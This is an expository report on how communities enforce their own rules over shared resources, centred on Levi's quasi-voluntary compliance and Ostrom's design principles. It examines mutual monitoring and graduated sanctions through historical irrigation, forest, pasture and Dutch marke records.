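# Mutual Monitoring and Graduated Sanctions: How Groups Keep Their Own Rules

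## What quasi-voluntary compliance is and why it is puzzling

Quasi-voluntary compliance occurs when people choose to follow a rule because they expect others to follow it, in a setting where anyone caught breaking it faces a penalty. Margaret Levi, an American political scientist, used the term in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) to explain why most people pay taxes even when no collector is watching them. Elinor Ostrom applied it in *Governing the Commons* (1990) to communities that have shared meadows, forests and irrigation canals, some of them for centuries, under rules the members made themselves. Where these arrangements lasted, the penalty for a first offence was usually small, and members monitored one another, which most economic theory of the time implied nobody would bother to do.

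On a canal shared by ten farms, a rule might give each farmer the same number of hours with the gate open. A farmer who leaves the gate open for an extra hour gets a better crop, while each farm downstream loses a little water. Every other farmer has the same reason to take extra water. If they all do, the farms at the end of the canal go dry, and nobody can plan a planting season around the water.

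The canal causes trouble because water that one farmer takes is gone for the rest, and because it is hard to keep people away from an open channel that runs past all their fields. A resource with both features is called a common-pool resource. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), lists groundwater basins, lakes, fisheries and forests alongside irrigation systems. Private goods such as food are also used up, but a shopkeeper can refuse to hand them over. Public goods such as weather forecasts are hard to withhold from anyone, but one person's use leaves as much for the next. Paul Samuelson's 1954 classification included only private and public goods, and Ostrom and her husband Vincent added common-pool resources in 1977. She calls the people who draw on such a resource "appropriators", but this report uses the simpler word "users".

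### Two layers of free riding

The best-known statement of the canal problem is Garrett Hardin's 1968 "tragedy of the commons", about a pasture open to all. Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only a share of the damage, so each adds animals until the pasture fails. Ostrom gives a version with two herders. If each holds back to half the number of animals the meadow can carry, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many animals as they can sell at a profit, each earns nothing. If only one holds back, he loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. A herder therefore earns more by overgrazing whatever his neighbour does. He gets 11 instead of 10 if the neighbour holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the neighbour overgrazes. So both engage in ordinary, or first-order, free riding by overgrazing, and each earns nothing instead of 10.

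Mancur Olson had already generalised the point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested people will not act to further their common interest unless their group is quite small or some coercion or special device pushes them to. He was less pessimistic than readers often remember. Ostrom points out that he left open whether intermediate groups would act, and that he defined these groups by how noticeable each member's actions are rather than by their size. Ten farms on a canal might well qualify, provided that someone watches what each farm does.

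In theory, an outside authority can solve the problem by taking 2 units from any herder who overgrazes. If his neighbour holds back, a herder then gets 10 by holding back too and 9 by cheating. If his neighbour cheats, he loses 1 by holding back and 2 by cheating. Both herders therefore hold back. Hardin and others concluded that shared resources need either a strong state above the users or private owners. Ostrom objects that the authority in this model knows exactly what the meadow can bear, sees every offence, never fines the wrong herder and costs nothing to run. No real authority is like that, and many canals are far from any authority.

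The standard argument was that farmers would not enforce the rule themselves, because enforcement is also a shared benefit and each farmer is tempted to leave it to others. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), Ostrom describes a typical laboratory game in which a contribution of 10 units returns 5 to every member of the group, including the contributor. In a group of ten, the contribution produces 50 units for the group but leaves the contributor 5 worse off. A night patrol has the same structure if the farmer who walks it gives up sleep and labour worth 10 and saves water worth 5 to each of ten farms. The farmers as a group should want a patrol every night, but each should want someone else to walk it. Reporting a neighbour is even less attractive, because the neighbour will also resent the farmer who reports.

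This is second-order free riding, which means enjoying the order that enforcement brings while leaving the work of watching and punishing to others. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Ostrom quotes, wrote in 1989 that punishment "almost invariably is costly to the punisher", while its benefits are spread thinly over the whole group. Robert Bates made a similar point about founding institutions, since everyone would profit from the rules but would rather leave others to draw them up. Punishing people who fail to punish does not help, because somebody has to take on that burden too. On this reasoning, nobody in a group without an outside enforcer will keep watch, and the group's rules will soon collapse.

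People behave that way much less often than the argument implies. Ostrom remarks that many vote, join associations and pay their taxes honestly. In every self-organised resource regime known to have lasted for generations, the members put effort into watching and sanctioning each other. Taxes come first here because Levi built her account on them.

### Levi's account

In Levi's theory, rulers are predatory in the sense that they try to raise as much revenue as they can. *Hükmetmek ve Gelir Üzerine* (Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu, 2022), a Turkish review of Levi's book, lists three limits on them: their bargaining power relative to their subjects, the cost of negotiating and collecting, and their discount rate, or how much more they value money now than money later. A ruler who had to extract every payment by force would spend much of the revenue on collectors, so even a selfish ruler gains when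 subjects pay without being forced each time.

Levi argues that taxpayers will pay when they are confident that the ruler will keep the bargain and deliver what the taxes are for, and that other taxpayers will pay their share. Payment is voluntary in that most people choose to pay when nobody is directly forcing them. It is only "quasi-voluntary" because, in the words that Ostrom quotes, "the noncompliant are subject to coercion - if they are caught". Levi's taxpayers are calculating, and they dread being "suckers" who pay while others do not.

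In Levi's account, coercion deters some would-be evaders, but it also reassures honest taxpayers. A taxpayer who sees an evader punished learns that cheats are not free to take advantage of her payment. Earlier theorists of repeated cooperation, among them Robert Axelrod, had treated "I will if you will" as an alternative to coercion. Levi argues that this kind of cooperation depends on coercion, because without some prospect of punishment nobody has good grounds for believing that the others will pay.

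Her book follows taxation through republican Rome, medieval and Renaissance France and England, Britain at the introduction of the income tax, and Australia. The comparison of France and England illustrates the theory. According to Yücedoğru and Akçaoğlu, Levi found that English rulers taxed more effectively than French ones, although they were weaker against their subjects, and she credited Parliament. A standing assembly made it easier for the crown and taxpayers to negotiate their exchange, and it made compliance more likely. France's stronger monarchy had no such body, which made its taxes harder to collect. This connects easily with the two beliefs, because an assembly that grants a tax can ask how the last one was spent, and those who consent to pay can see others consenting too.

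The case is suggestive evidence at best. France and England differed in many ways besides their assemblies, and a comparison of two countries cannot isolate one cause. John Markoff, who reviewed the book in 1989, objected that Levi had picked cases to suit her thesis. Tasha Fairfield later complained that Levi treats bargaining power so generally that historians cannot tell which facts to look for. Levi conceded that her cases were all Western and that other societies might work differently.

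Levi thought quasi-voluntary compliance was unlikely to be both high and lasting, and very hard to rebuild once it had declined. In her view, recovery often takes a war, a revolution or a crisis. If each person's payment depends on everyone else's, a few visible defections give others a reason to defect, and their defections give still more people a reason. Trust can build in the same way, but people are much less likely to notice an honest taxpayer than a scandal.

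### Between fear and goodwill

*Tax Morale in Australia* (2004) compares two long-standing rival explanations of why people pay taxes. One is that they fear detection and penalties. The other is that they feel they ought to pay, a motive the literature calls tax morale. Levi's account shares something with each but differs from both, and two thought experiments show how.

If people learn that half the town evades tax, but the chance of an audit stays the same, a taxpayer moved purely by fear has no reason to change, and one moved purely by duty also keeps paying. Levi's taxpayer starts to wonder whether she is a fool to pay. If the state instead abolishes all penalties, the fearful stop paying at once and the dutiful carry on, while Levi's taxpayer pays only until she concludes that the fearful have stopped. These motives are hard to distinguish in real tax data, because news of widespread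 evasion also suggests that evaders seldom get caught, which matters to the fearful too.

An editorial in the eJournal of Tax Research (2016) retells a story from the 1990s about a Russian tax inspector who could not believe how readily Swedes paid their taxes. A Swede told him that people paid because everyone else did and because the money went honestly to things that benefit society. The inspector replied that Russians avoided their taxes because they believed the opposite. This is only an anecdote, but the Swede's two reasons are nearly the same as Levi's two conditions.

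Levi's later work gives somewhat more weight to goodwill. Levi, Sacks and Tyler argue in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy* (2009) that people who accept their officials' right to govern are more likely to comply with taxes and military enlistment. Deferring to a government because it has the right to rule is different from checking whether the neighbours have paid. The two attitudes probably support each other, which makes it harder to say how much each contributes to compliance.

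The theory relies on conditional cooperators, whom Ostrom defines as people who start to cooperate when they expect others to reciprocate, and who continue as long as enough of the others do. She uses them to explain a recurring pattern in laboratory games like the one with the 10-unit contribution. In a single round, or the first of several, players contribute between 40 and 60 per cent of what they have, though a player who cared only about money would contribute nothing. Contributions fall over later rounds, and more than 70 per cent of players give nothing in a final round that they know is the last. Players who expect others to cooperate are also more likely to cooperate themselves. That expectation should not matter to a purely selfish player, because giving nothing earns the most whatever the others do.

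Contributions decline because conditional cooperators differ in how much free riding they will tolerate. The least patient cut back first, which disappoints the next least patient, and so on, until only the most determined still contribute. No one has to be greedy for this to happen. Even a group of mostly well-disposed people can stop cooperating if they cannot find out or influence what the others do. Conditional cooperation is a disposition that can turn into quasi-voluntary compliance once there is a rule and a credible penalty for breaking it.

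### Ostrom's change

Ostrom drew up eight "design principles" that the long-lived institutions in her study had in common. The fourth and fifth concern enforcement. Under the fourth, monitors "actively audit CPR conditions and appropriator behavior" and "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators" (a CPR is a common-pool resource, and appropriators are its users). Under the fifth, users who violate operational rules "are likely to be assessed graduated sanctions" by other users, by officials accountable to them, or by both, depending on "the seriousness and context of the offense". The other six principles are clear boundaries, a fit between the rules and local conditions, a say for most users in changing the rules, cheap and quick ways to resolve conflicts, freedom from outside interference with the users' right to organise, and, for larger systems, nested layers of organisation.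 A later table, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, relaxes the fourth principle by requiring only that monitors be "at least partially accountable" to the users.

Ostrom changed the source of the coercion in Levi's theory. Levi normally has a ruler supply it, although her argument does not rule out other enforcers. In Ostrom's cases no outside authority was present enough to enforce the rules from day to day, so the users had to do it. She also denies that good reputations and shared norms could have been enough on their own. If they had been, she argues, the users could have done without monitoring and sanctions, but they did not do so in any of the long-lasting cases. This inference assumes that communities would not pay for guards for generations if they did not need them. The assumption is reasonable, though habit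 and ceremony preserve many useless offices.

The change brings back a difficulty that Levi could leave aside. Her ruler enforces the rules because he keeps the revenue. A farmer on the canal has no such income, so he faces the full problem of second-order free riding. Ostrom observes that users do monitor, and concludes that monitoring must burden them less, or benefit them more, than theorists had supposed. Where farmers take turns drawing water, the next in line is already waiting by the gate, so watching takes him little extra effort. Monitoring also helps a user whose own compliance depends on other people's, because he needs to know how many are complying. If he patrols and catches nobody, he learns that it is safe to keep following the rule. The calculation with the ten farms leaves out this private benefit.

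Evidence has to settle whether that return is large enough to cover the cost. It also has to settle the question of the small first penalty, which looks odd as a deterrent because if cheats seldom get caught, a light fine should make cheating a good gamble. Ostrom argues that most first offenders are ordinary compliers in difficulty, that a reminder is enough to bring them back, and that a heavy fine would turn them against the rules. The person who imposes the penalty may also need some leniency one day.

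It is also unclear whether light penalties cause compliance. Ostrom took her principles from institutions that had survived, and she says these cases prove the feasibility "but obviously not the likelihood" of self-government. In a village where nearly everyone keeps the rules for some other reason, such as long acquaintance or a plentiful river, a few guards and token fines would be enough. Light penalties would then be a result of compliance, and a village that copied them in order to produce it would be disappointed.

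## Case studies of long-lived commons

The youngest institution from which Ostrom drew her principles was more than a century old, and the oldest had lasted over a thousand years. She relied on other people's fieldwork and archival research in eastern Spain, Japan, Switzerland and the Philippines. Users in all four places had strong reasons to cheat. Stealing water in a dry season could save a Spanish farmer's whole crop, and fines were seldom more than a small fraction of what an offender stood to gain. Ostrom still found that users followed the rules to a remarkable degree.

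### Water guards and water courts in Spain

A *huerta* is an irrigated district around a Spanish town. In 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals in the huerta of Valencia met in a monastery and wrote down who could draw water, how they would share it in good and bad years, and what fines they would levy. Some of the rules dated from the period of Muslim rule, which ended in 1238.

When water is low, as it usually is, the farmers along a channel irrigate in order from its head to its tail. Each takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. A farmer who fails to open his gate when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. He doesn't know exactly when his turn will come, so as it approaches he works in the fields nearest the canal, where he can watch the neighbours ahead of him and the ditch-riders, the guards whose wages he helps to pay.

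The farmers elect a syndic, who runs the canal, hires the ditch-riders and must own and farm land that the canal serves. In the Middle Ages, the farmers on one Valencian canal instead gave the post to whoever bid the lowest price to run the canal for three years. He had to work out in advance how many guards that sum would cover. The farmers split the bill in proportion to their irrigated land.

The Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court, has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside Valencia's cathedral. Anyone can bring a complaint about a neighbour, a ditch-rider or a syndic. The syndics of seven canals act as judges, but a syndic stands aside when his own canal is in dispute. They hear cases in public, without lawyers, and decide them on the spot. In nearby Murcia, the farmers on each stretch of canal nominate their own guard, who usually comes from that stretch. The members of Murcia's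 court are drawn by lot every month, and Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson, who studied these districts, describe its procedure as "oral, public, summary, and cheap". Alicante's farmers trade their water rights as paper scrip. The irrigation community posts a notice outside the tavern listing who received how much water in the last round, so farmers can check on their neighbours.

The best numbers come from Castellón, a huerta organised much like Valencia's, where the historian Thomas Glick studied the books in which officials recorded fines. The books list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. In 42 per cent of the cases, somebody had tried to get water he had no right to. The others concerned harm to neighbours or to the public, such as flooding a road or a fallow field. The regulations authorised high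 fines, but offenders paid a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means.

Ostrom uses these books to estimate how often people cheated. Castellón had about 1,000 households, and if each had a turn every two weeks, it had about 25 chances a year to steal. About 200 thefts were recorded out of these 25,000 chances, a rate of 0.8 per cent. She allows that the guards missed some thefts, but says the record would still be remarkable if the true figure were four times as high.

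How remarkable the low rate of recorded theft is depends on how many thefts the guards missed, which the books don't record. If the guards caught only one theft in fifty, the recorded rate of 0.8 per cent would mean that farmers stole at 40 per cent of their opportunities. Detection that poor seems unlikely because the next farmer in line was waiting for the same water, but this is an inference from the setting, not from the records. The books do show that guards watched closely. Ostrom estimates that about a third of the irrigators had an encounter with a guard in any given year.

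### Closed mountains in Japan and counted cows in Switzerland

Margaret McKean estimated that Japanese villages managed about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867. She had found no commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still held in common. The villages she studied in detail opened the mountain only on set days, so a guard did not need to measure anyone's harvest. Anyone he met there on another day was breaking the rules. Harvests were also easy to watch. In one village, each household sent one adult to cut winter fodder. The cutters waited for the temple bell, advanced across the slope in a line, and later divided the dried grass into equal bundles and drew lots for them.

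Most villages hired "detectives", who rode through the commons every day in pairs. In some places this was among the most prestigious jobs open to a young man, while in others all eligible men took turns. One village had no detectives and let anyone report an offence. A detective could settle an occasional breach quietly by demanding cash and sake, which he kept. The offender also lost what he had cut, and had to pay the village to get back his tools and horses. These fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how readily the offender made amends. In the worst cases the village ostracised or banished him.

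Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people studied by the anthropologist Robert Netting, needed much less patrolling. A regulation of 1517 forbids any villager to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. A local official could fine anyone who exceeded the limit and keep half of the money. Cows are hard to hide, and the villagers have to count them anyway, because the number each family sends determines its share of the summer's cheese. A family that left a cow out of the count would lose that cow's share of the cheese. The villagers manage timber in a similar way. The forester marks the trees, teams of households fell them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery decides who gets which stack. Nobody may cut wood at any other time of year, so anyone seen doing so is clearly breaking the rules.

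Törbel provides weaker evidence for graduated sanctions. Ostrom lists it among the places that use them, but she describes the fines for extra cows as "substantial" and doesn't mention a scale that starts small. Her evidence for light first penalties comes mainly from Japan and Castellón.

### Rebuilding a dam in the Philippines

A *zanjera* is a society of farmers in the northern Philippines who build and maintain an irrigation system together. Many began when tenants without money built a canal on a landowner's dry fields in return for the right to farm part of them. Robert Siy studied nine zanjeras that share a dam 100 metres long, made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys the dam at least once a year, and sometimes three or four times. Rebuilding it takes several hundred people about a week, and the work is sometimes dangerous.

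In 1980 each working member owed an average of 39 days of unpaid labour on the dam and canals and at meetings, and missed slightly more than two of them. Ostrom puts attendance at about 94 per cent. In five of the nine societies members paid all their fines for absence, and only one society had serious trouble collecting them.

The builders divide the dam into seven sections, roughly in proportion to the size of each team, so every team can see how far the others have got. In the typical zanjera, each farmer has one plot near the head of the canal and another near its tail, so in a drought the members can spread the loss evenly by not watering the bottom section. Officials receive plots at the tail as their pay, which gives them a reason to make sure the water gets that far.

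Ostrom disputes Siy's description of the labour as voluntary, because members face penalties for staying away and the only voluntary decision is whether to belong. The by-laws usually allow a society to expel a member and confiscate his land, in a district where many people are landless. A farmer who considers missing a day's work may therefore fear losing his land as well as paying the fine. Siy's attendance figures cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of this threat.

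### Why users watch one another

Ostrom's explanation starts with the effort monitoring takes, which depends on the rules. On a canal with a fixed rotation, it takes almost none. The farmer waiting at the gate keeps his neighbour from running over his turn, and the neighbour keeps him from starting early. The fodder cutters in their line and the dam builders on adjoining sections watch each other just as easily.

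Communities that write their own rules can learn from experience which ones are easy to enforce. Ostrom returned to this point years later in a talk reported by the Center for International Forestry Research (CIFOR), where she said that some forest users forbid cutting at night. Anyone who hears cutting in the dark knows that someone is breaking the rule, whereas a limit on quantity requires somebody to measure the wood.

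Some monitoring still takes effort, and Ostrom points to the rewards for doing it. Guards receive wages, a share of the fines, or sake, and those who catch offenders gain standing in the village. Users can dismiss guards who slack. They also keep watch themselves, so they may notice an offence that a guard misses.

A share of the fines cannot have been a strong incentive everywhere. In Castellón the accuser received a third of each fine, but the fines were only a few pennies, and accusing a neighbour could start a quarrel. Paying guards from fines also means that they earn more when more people break the rules. The Japanese detectives expected more trespassers in the days before the mountain opened, and took plenty of sake from those they caught. Ostrom notes that some other communities pay guards a share of the harvest at the end of the year, which gives them a direct interest in preventing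 offences.

The Kirindi Oya irrigation project in Sri Lanka, one of Elinor Ostrom's failed cases, offers a rough comparison. Until 1958, local water headmen received a share of the farmers' crop. Some were vigorous, but others were slack or deferred to the big landowners. A reform then replaced them with secretaries paid from a fixed levy on every acre, cultivated or not. Several secretaries later told an interviewer that they did not bring cases against farmers who stole water but regularly did against those who failed to pay the levy. By the mid-1970s, officials had received 200 reports of water theft and pursued none of them. The change in pay was not the only cause. The reform also gave the secretaries fewer powers than the headmen, and politicians protected their supporters.

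In the last part of Ostrom's explanation, watchers learn whether other people are complying. A farmer who finds an offender can ask what happened, join in deciding the penalty, and then decide whether to go on complying himself. Ostrom argues that commitment and monitoring therefore support each other. People who have promised to comply if others do have a reason to watch, and what they see usually gives them a reason to keep the promise.

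This argument is more persuasive for a glance along the canal than for a night on patrol, because a farmer who stayed in bed can ask the next morning what the patrol saw. The information is also useless to a farmer who would have complied, or cheated, regardless. In Ostrom's own cases, users did the easy monitoring themselves, while paid guards or men serving a compulsory turn did the more demanding work. The problem of second-order free riding then becomes one of collecting dues and filling a rota. Both are much easier to check than whether each farmer has been watching the others, and this may be the more important reason why patrols continued for centuries.

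### Why the first penalty is small

The small fines in these cases cannot have worked mainly by making cheating unprofitable. If stolen water saves a crop, a fine of a few pennies will not deter the thief even if he is certain to be caught. Ostrom argues that being caught matters in other ways. The guard stops the offence and may take back what the offender gained. The offender learns that others who try the same thing are likely to be caught too, which makes him more confident that his neighbours are complying. He also loses some of his reputation for reliability, which is valuable to someone who will deal with the same families all his life.

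On this view, a larger fine would add little, and it could turn someone who usually complies but is in difficulty against the rules. The people who set the penalty usually know whose crop is failing and who is merely greedy, so they can be lenient with the first and increase the penalty for anyone who keeps offending. In the talk that CIFOR reported, she contrasted this with her earlier research in cities, where penalties are higher because offenders are unlikely to be caught. The contrast suggests that light penalties suit places where people see much of what their neighbours do.

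A former detective in the village of Hirano told McKean that he was patrolling the closed mountain one day when he came upon thirty people cutting poles for their vegetable trellises, including the heads of leading households. They believed that the headman had set the opening day too late and that their crops could not wait. The village fined them, but had them donate to the school instead of giving the usual sake. In this way it upheld the rule while partly admitting that the date had been wrong. Thirty heavy fines would probably have been less well accepted.

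Two-thirds of the people fined in a year in the Castellón books appear only once. Ostrom takes this as a sign of occasional lapses, but imperfect detection could produce the same pattern. If a farmer steals ten times a year and the guards catch one theft in twenty, he escapes altogether in most years. Among such farmers who are caught in a given year, nearly four in five are caught exactly once. In the books, they would look like people who had offended once and stopped. The remaining third of those fined were repeat offenders, and 12 per cent of the repeaters had more than five cases in the year. Small fines did not stop them. Graduated sanctions would imply that their fines rose with each offence, but Ostrom gives no figures on this.

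Glick suggested to Ostrom in correspondence that the fines were low enough for a farmer who really needed extra water to find them worth paying, so that the system tolerated minor cheating. Anyone who challenged a ditch-rider, or cheated on a larger scale, ended up in the king's court. On this reading, the fine was closer to a price than to a reminder. The distinction matters for a farmer who overdraws every dry year and always pays promptly. If the fine is a price, it is working as intended, but if it is a reminder, it has failed and should be raised. On either reading, farmers would have lost crops in emergencies under a rigid rule with a heavy fine.

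### Yamanaka and Shiwa

The commons in the Japanese village of Yamanaka survived the depression of the 1930s, even though almost everyone was breaking the rules and almost everyone knew it. People went in at night, cut trees above the permitted size and used forbidden tools. According to McKean, they took only what they desperately needed because they wanted the commons to survive. Inspectors and other witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy, and because they believed the trouble was temporary and could do no lasting harm.

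During a severe drought in Shiwa, farmers were tempted to break the dikes and let water into their own fields. The guards were farmers too and were as tempted as anyone, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over. In Ostrom's account, guards who share the users' interests are normally a strength, but in Shiwa those shared interests became a problem during the drought.

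Ostrom uses the two cases to argue against earlier models of repeated cooperation. Many of these relied on trigger strategies, in which everyone cooperates until someone cheats and then stops, sometimes for good. She had not seen this in the field. Users tolerate some cheating, and how much depends on their circumstances. Taking an extra tree in Yamanaka did each neighbour little harm, but breaking a dike in Shiwa could save one farmer and ruin others.

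This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a commons survives widespread cheating, one can say that its users were tolerant, and if it collapses, one can say that the cheating went beyond what they would accept. To avoid this, someone has to estimate the damage from a breach before seeing how the village responds. An outsider could probably have done so in these two villages. Yamanaka also does not fit neatly with the idea that people comply because they see others complying. Villagers there saw others breaking the rules and still restrained themselves, apparently because they expected the rules to return when times improved.

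### Survivors and failures

Because these commons all survived, they cannot show how many villages had detectives and small fines and lost their forests anyway. Ostrom called her list of principles "still quite speculative" and declined to claim that any of them was necessary. It is also unclear whether light penalties or compliance came first, because the origins of these arrangements are lost. By her own account, the long-lasting commons shared other features that could help explain their compliance: their populations were stable, families expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, and users did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity.

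Elinor Ostrom also studied commons that failed or were fragile, which allows some comparison with the long-lived ones. The most instructive is Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, where crews hauled in half-mile nets from the beach. There was room for only two nets at once, so the fishers followed an elaborate rotation that gave every net a turn at the best place and time of day. The anthropologist Paul Alexander lived there for two years and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, except when people challenged the system itself, even though there were three murders and seventeen other serious assaults in the village during his stay.

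The Mawelle fishery still failed because it had too many nets, when twenty to thirty would have been enough. A 1933 law was supposed to freeze the number at 32, but officials did not enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. In the 1960s a local entrepreneur and a rival each used political connections to get more nets registered. When other fishers tried to keep the new nets out of the rotation, a brawl broke out at sea and the police came to make sure the nets were included. By 1966 the official number was 108, and in 1971 the average net was used seven times. Mawelle's fishers could police the order of turns on their own beach, but they could not control how many people joined the rotation. Monitoring was therefore not enough, whether or not they also had graduated sanctions. Ostrom is inconsistent on that point, since her summary table credits Mawelle with both, while her text credits it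 with monitoring alone.

The other failures are less useful for isolating the effect of enforcement, because the groups lacked so much else that they might have failed even with good guards. In the Turkish port of Bodrum, officials rarely enforced a rule that kept trawlers three miles offshore, and rival groups of fishers had no common body where they could agree on their own rules. The Kirindi Oya canal served a very large number of poor settlers from different backgrounds, who had little attachment to the land or to one another.

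Southern California offers a cleaner comparison because the same places can be studied before and after a change, which rules out differences in geology and climate. Competing pumpers were draining three groundwater basins near Los Angeles and had no monitoring or sanctions among themselves. After lawsuits and years of negotiation, they agreed on limits and a system to enforce them, and these arrangements had lasted thirty or forty years by the time Ostrom wrote. But by her count, the basins had two of the eight principles before the change and all eight afterwards. Because six changed together, the comparison cannot show how much monitoring or sanctions contributed.

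Only one of Ostrom's cases comes close to an experiment. At Gal Oya, a large irrigation project in Sri Lanka, a research institute and Cornell University sent young graduates to live among farmers who distrusted the officials and one another. The organisers started with small jobs, such as repairing a gate or clearing silt from a channel, and then helped groups of about a dozen farmers form lasting associations. Ostrom describes a dramatic turnaround but classes the new institutions as fragile. Her table records that the farmers monitored one another but has no information on graduated sanctions.

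## Archives of European commons over centuries

The farmers of Berkum, in the eastern Netherlands, wrote down rules for their shared land in 1300, and their association dissolved only in the 1990s. These associations, called *marken*, governed heath, peat bog, meadow and pasture, and recorded their rules in a book, the *markeboek*. Many of these books survive, so historians can follow one common over centuries, which Ostrom could rarely do, and count how often the members attached a penalty to a rule.

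### Counting the penalties

De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, studied the recorded rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. They included only commons that had lasted at least 180 years and had recorded rules in at least three different years. They split the entries into single rules and noted whether each carried a penalty, whether the penalty rose with repeated offences, whether it varied with the offender or the circumstances, and whether people who kept quiet about an offence were also liable. They counted each time commoners made or changed a rule as one "regulatory activity".

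| Country | Commons | Mean lifespan (years) | Regulatory activities per common | Share with a sanction | Graduated sanctions (ratio) | Differentiated sanctions (ratio) | Share on subsoil resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 | 331.9 | 368.8 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Spain | 7 | 241.7 | 183.6 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| England | 7 | 153.6 | 65.5 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

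The average lifespan of the English commons is below the study's minimum, and De Moor and colleagues do not explain why. But they warn that the dates reflect which documents survive, and that English courts probably regulated these commons long before the records begin.

More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no penalty, and hardly any penalties rose with repeated offences. De Moor and colleagues conclude that they cannot give graduated sanctions an "important, let alone decisive role" in the survival of these commons. They do not say whether the Dutch figure for graduated penalties, 0.07, is a share of all rules or only of the penalties. If it is a share of all rules, about one Dutch penalty in six was graduated, which is still a small minority.

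The marke of Exel adopted a graduated penalty in 1621, after complaints that some people kept too many sheep. Its assembly ordered a count on St Lambert's Day, 27 September, and set the fine for anyone over his limit at "6 stuivers for each sheep at the first offence" and twice as much at the second. It left the penalty for a third offence open. Such penalties were rare in Exel's part of the country. Van Weeren and De Moor, in *Controlling the commoners* (2014), found graduated penalties in only 20 of 1,137 by-laws from four Dutch marken, Exel among them. Those by-laws contain about 550 penalties, so roughly 4 per cent were graduated.

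The marke of Coevorden used graduated penalties most. Twenty-five of these concerned unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses, and neglected fences and ditches. De Moor and colleagues suggest that commoners kept graduation for immediate threats to crops and livestock, but a fine that starts low is an odd response to an emergency. Another explanation is that these offences were mostly neglected duties that the offender could still put right, so the early fines served as reminders. Under the branding rule, a man who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder, a silver coin. If he had not branded them within eight days, he paid another, and after a third warning he lost the animals.

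### Penalties that depend on who and when

De Moor and colleagues call a penalty "differentiated" if it varies for the same offence depending on the offender's status or the circumstances. A large part of the Spanish penalties were differentiated. The Dutch ratio is only 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with van Weeren and De Moor's conclusion that status, time and place mattered more in Dutch penalties than the number of offences.

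Van Weeren and De Moor studied four marken where outsiders usually paid twice the fine that members paid. They suggest that the higher fine made up for the dues outsiders never contributed. In the much harsher Dunsborger Hattemer marke, members could wreck an outsider's cart and behead his animals. They would not have done this to one another, since a ruined member could no longer pay his share.

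Penalties were also heavier at night. In 1654 an outsider who took turf from the marke of Raalterwoold by day without permission lost the turf, and one who did so at night also paid 10 gold guilders. In 1806 the same marke doubled several fines for members who offended between sunset and sunrise. If guards catch half of the daytime thieves and a quarter of those at night, a fine of 2 guilders costs a daytime thief 1 guilder on average, and the night-time fine has to be 4 guilders to cost a thief as much. The doubling suggests that these commoners considered the odds of detection, as economists would later recommend. Ostrom's explanation of light fines, in which most offenders need only a reminder, does not easily explain this.

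Part of the disagreement with Ostrom is about definitions. Her fifth principle lets a penalty depend on the context of the offence, so a higher fine for stealing at night fits it. De Moor and colleagues call such a fine differentiated and reserve "graduated" for penalties that rise with the number or severity of offences. Some of the Spanish penalties would therefore support Ostrom under her own definition. A double fine for outsiders supports her less, because it doesn't show that penalties start out mild.

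### Making it a duty to watch

In 1704 Raalterwoold set posts around part of its marshland and forbade anyone to cut sods or graze sheep inside them. The fine was 2 gold guilders. Sworn members, who had taken an oath to enforce the by-laws, owed "four times this fine", or 8 gold guilders, if they failed to report an offence. Van Weeren and De Moor in one place describe the rule as a fourfold fine for sworn members who broke the by-laws themselves, but in the Dutch text the fine is for failing to report an offence.

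This directly countered second-order free riding by making it an offence not to watch. Some marken also forced members to take a turn as monitors. Officers usually served for a year or two by rotation, and a member who paid the fine for refusing still had to serve. De Moor and Tukker, in *Survival without sanctioning* (2015), examined eight Dutch marken, including the four that van Weeren and De Moor studied, and found appointed monitors in every one throughout the period. The post was compulsory in four of the eight, and in seven anyone who reported an offence received part of the proceeds.

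A lax officer can be punished only if somebody notices, so officers have to be watched too. The marken relied on neighbours for this. Under a Raalterwoold rule of 1445, if two inhabitants pointed out stray cattle and the sworn members refused to impound them, the neighbours could do so themselves and keep half the fine. A rule of 1794 allowed the marke to dismiss a cattle pounder, the officer who penned up stray animals, if two witnesses of good character testified that he had knowingly let an offender go. Officers bore most of the liability for failing to act, and Van Weeren and De Moor found only two sets of by-laws that punished ordinary members for standing by.

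Even so, the officers often did their job badly. In 1696 the Dunsborger Hattemer marke dismissed its pounders after years of complaints. Raalterwoold appointed extra inspectors, but in 1761 it found that the impounding of sheep and geese was going worse than ever and stopped appointing any. Instead, it let all tenant farmers and peasants pen up the animals and collect the usual fee. This replaced a duty backed by fines with a reward open to everyone, though the book does not record whether it worked better.

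### Why English courts wrote more penalties

In the Netherlands the commoners met, usually once a year, to decide on the rules, which they enforced themselves. Spanish villagers took part through the village council. English commons belonged to a manor. The lord called the manor court and his steward presided, while a jury of tenants decided cases and formulated the rules (De Moor, Laborda-Pemán and colleagues, 2016, *Ruling the Commons*).

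De Moor and colleagues suggest that Dutch commoners understood the reasons for their rules, and felt responsible for the land, because they had debated the rules themselves. English commoners had less say, so the courts may have had to threaten penalties more often. Writing a penalty also takes time, so a group that must agree on every clause has a reason to leave out unnecessary ones. Over the life of the commons, the share of English rules with penalties rose until almost every rule had one, while the Dutch share fell.

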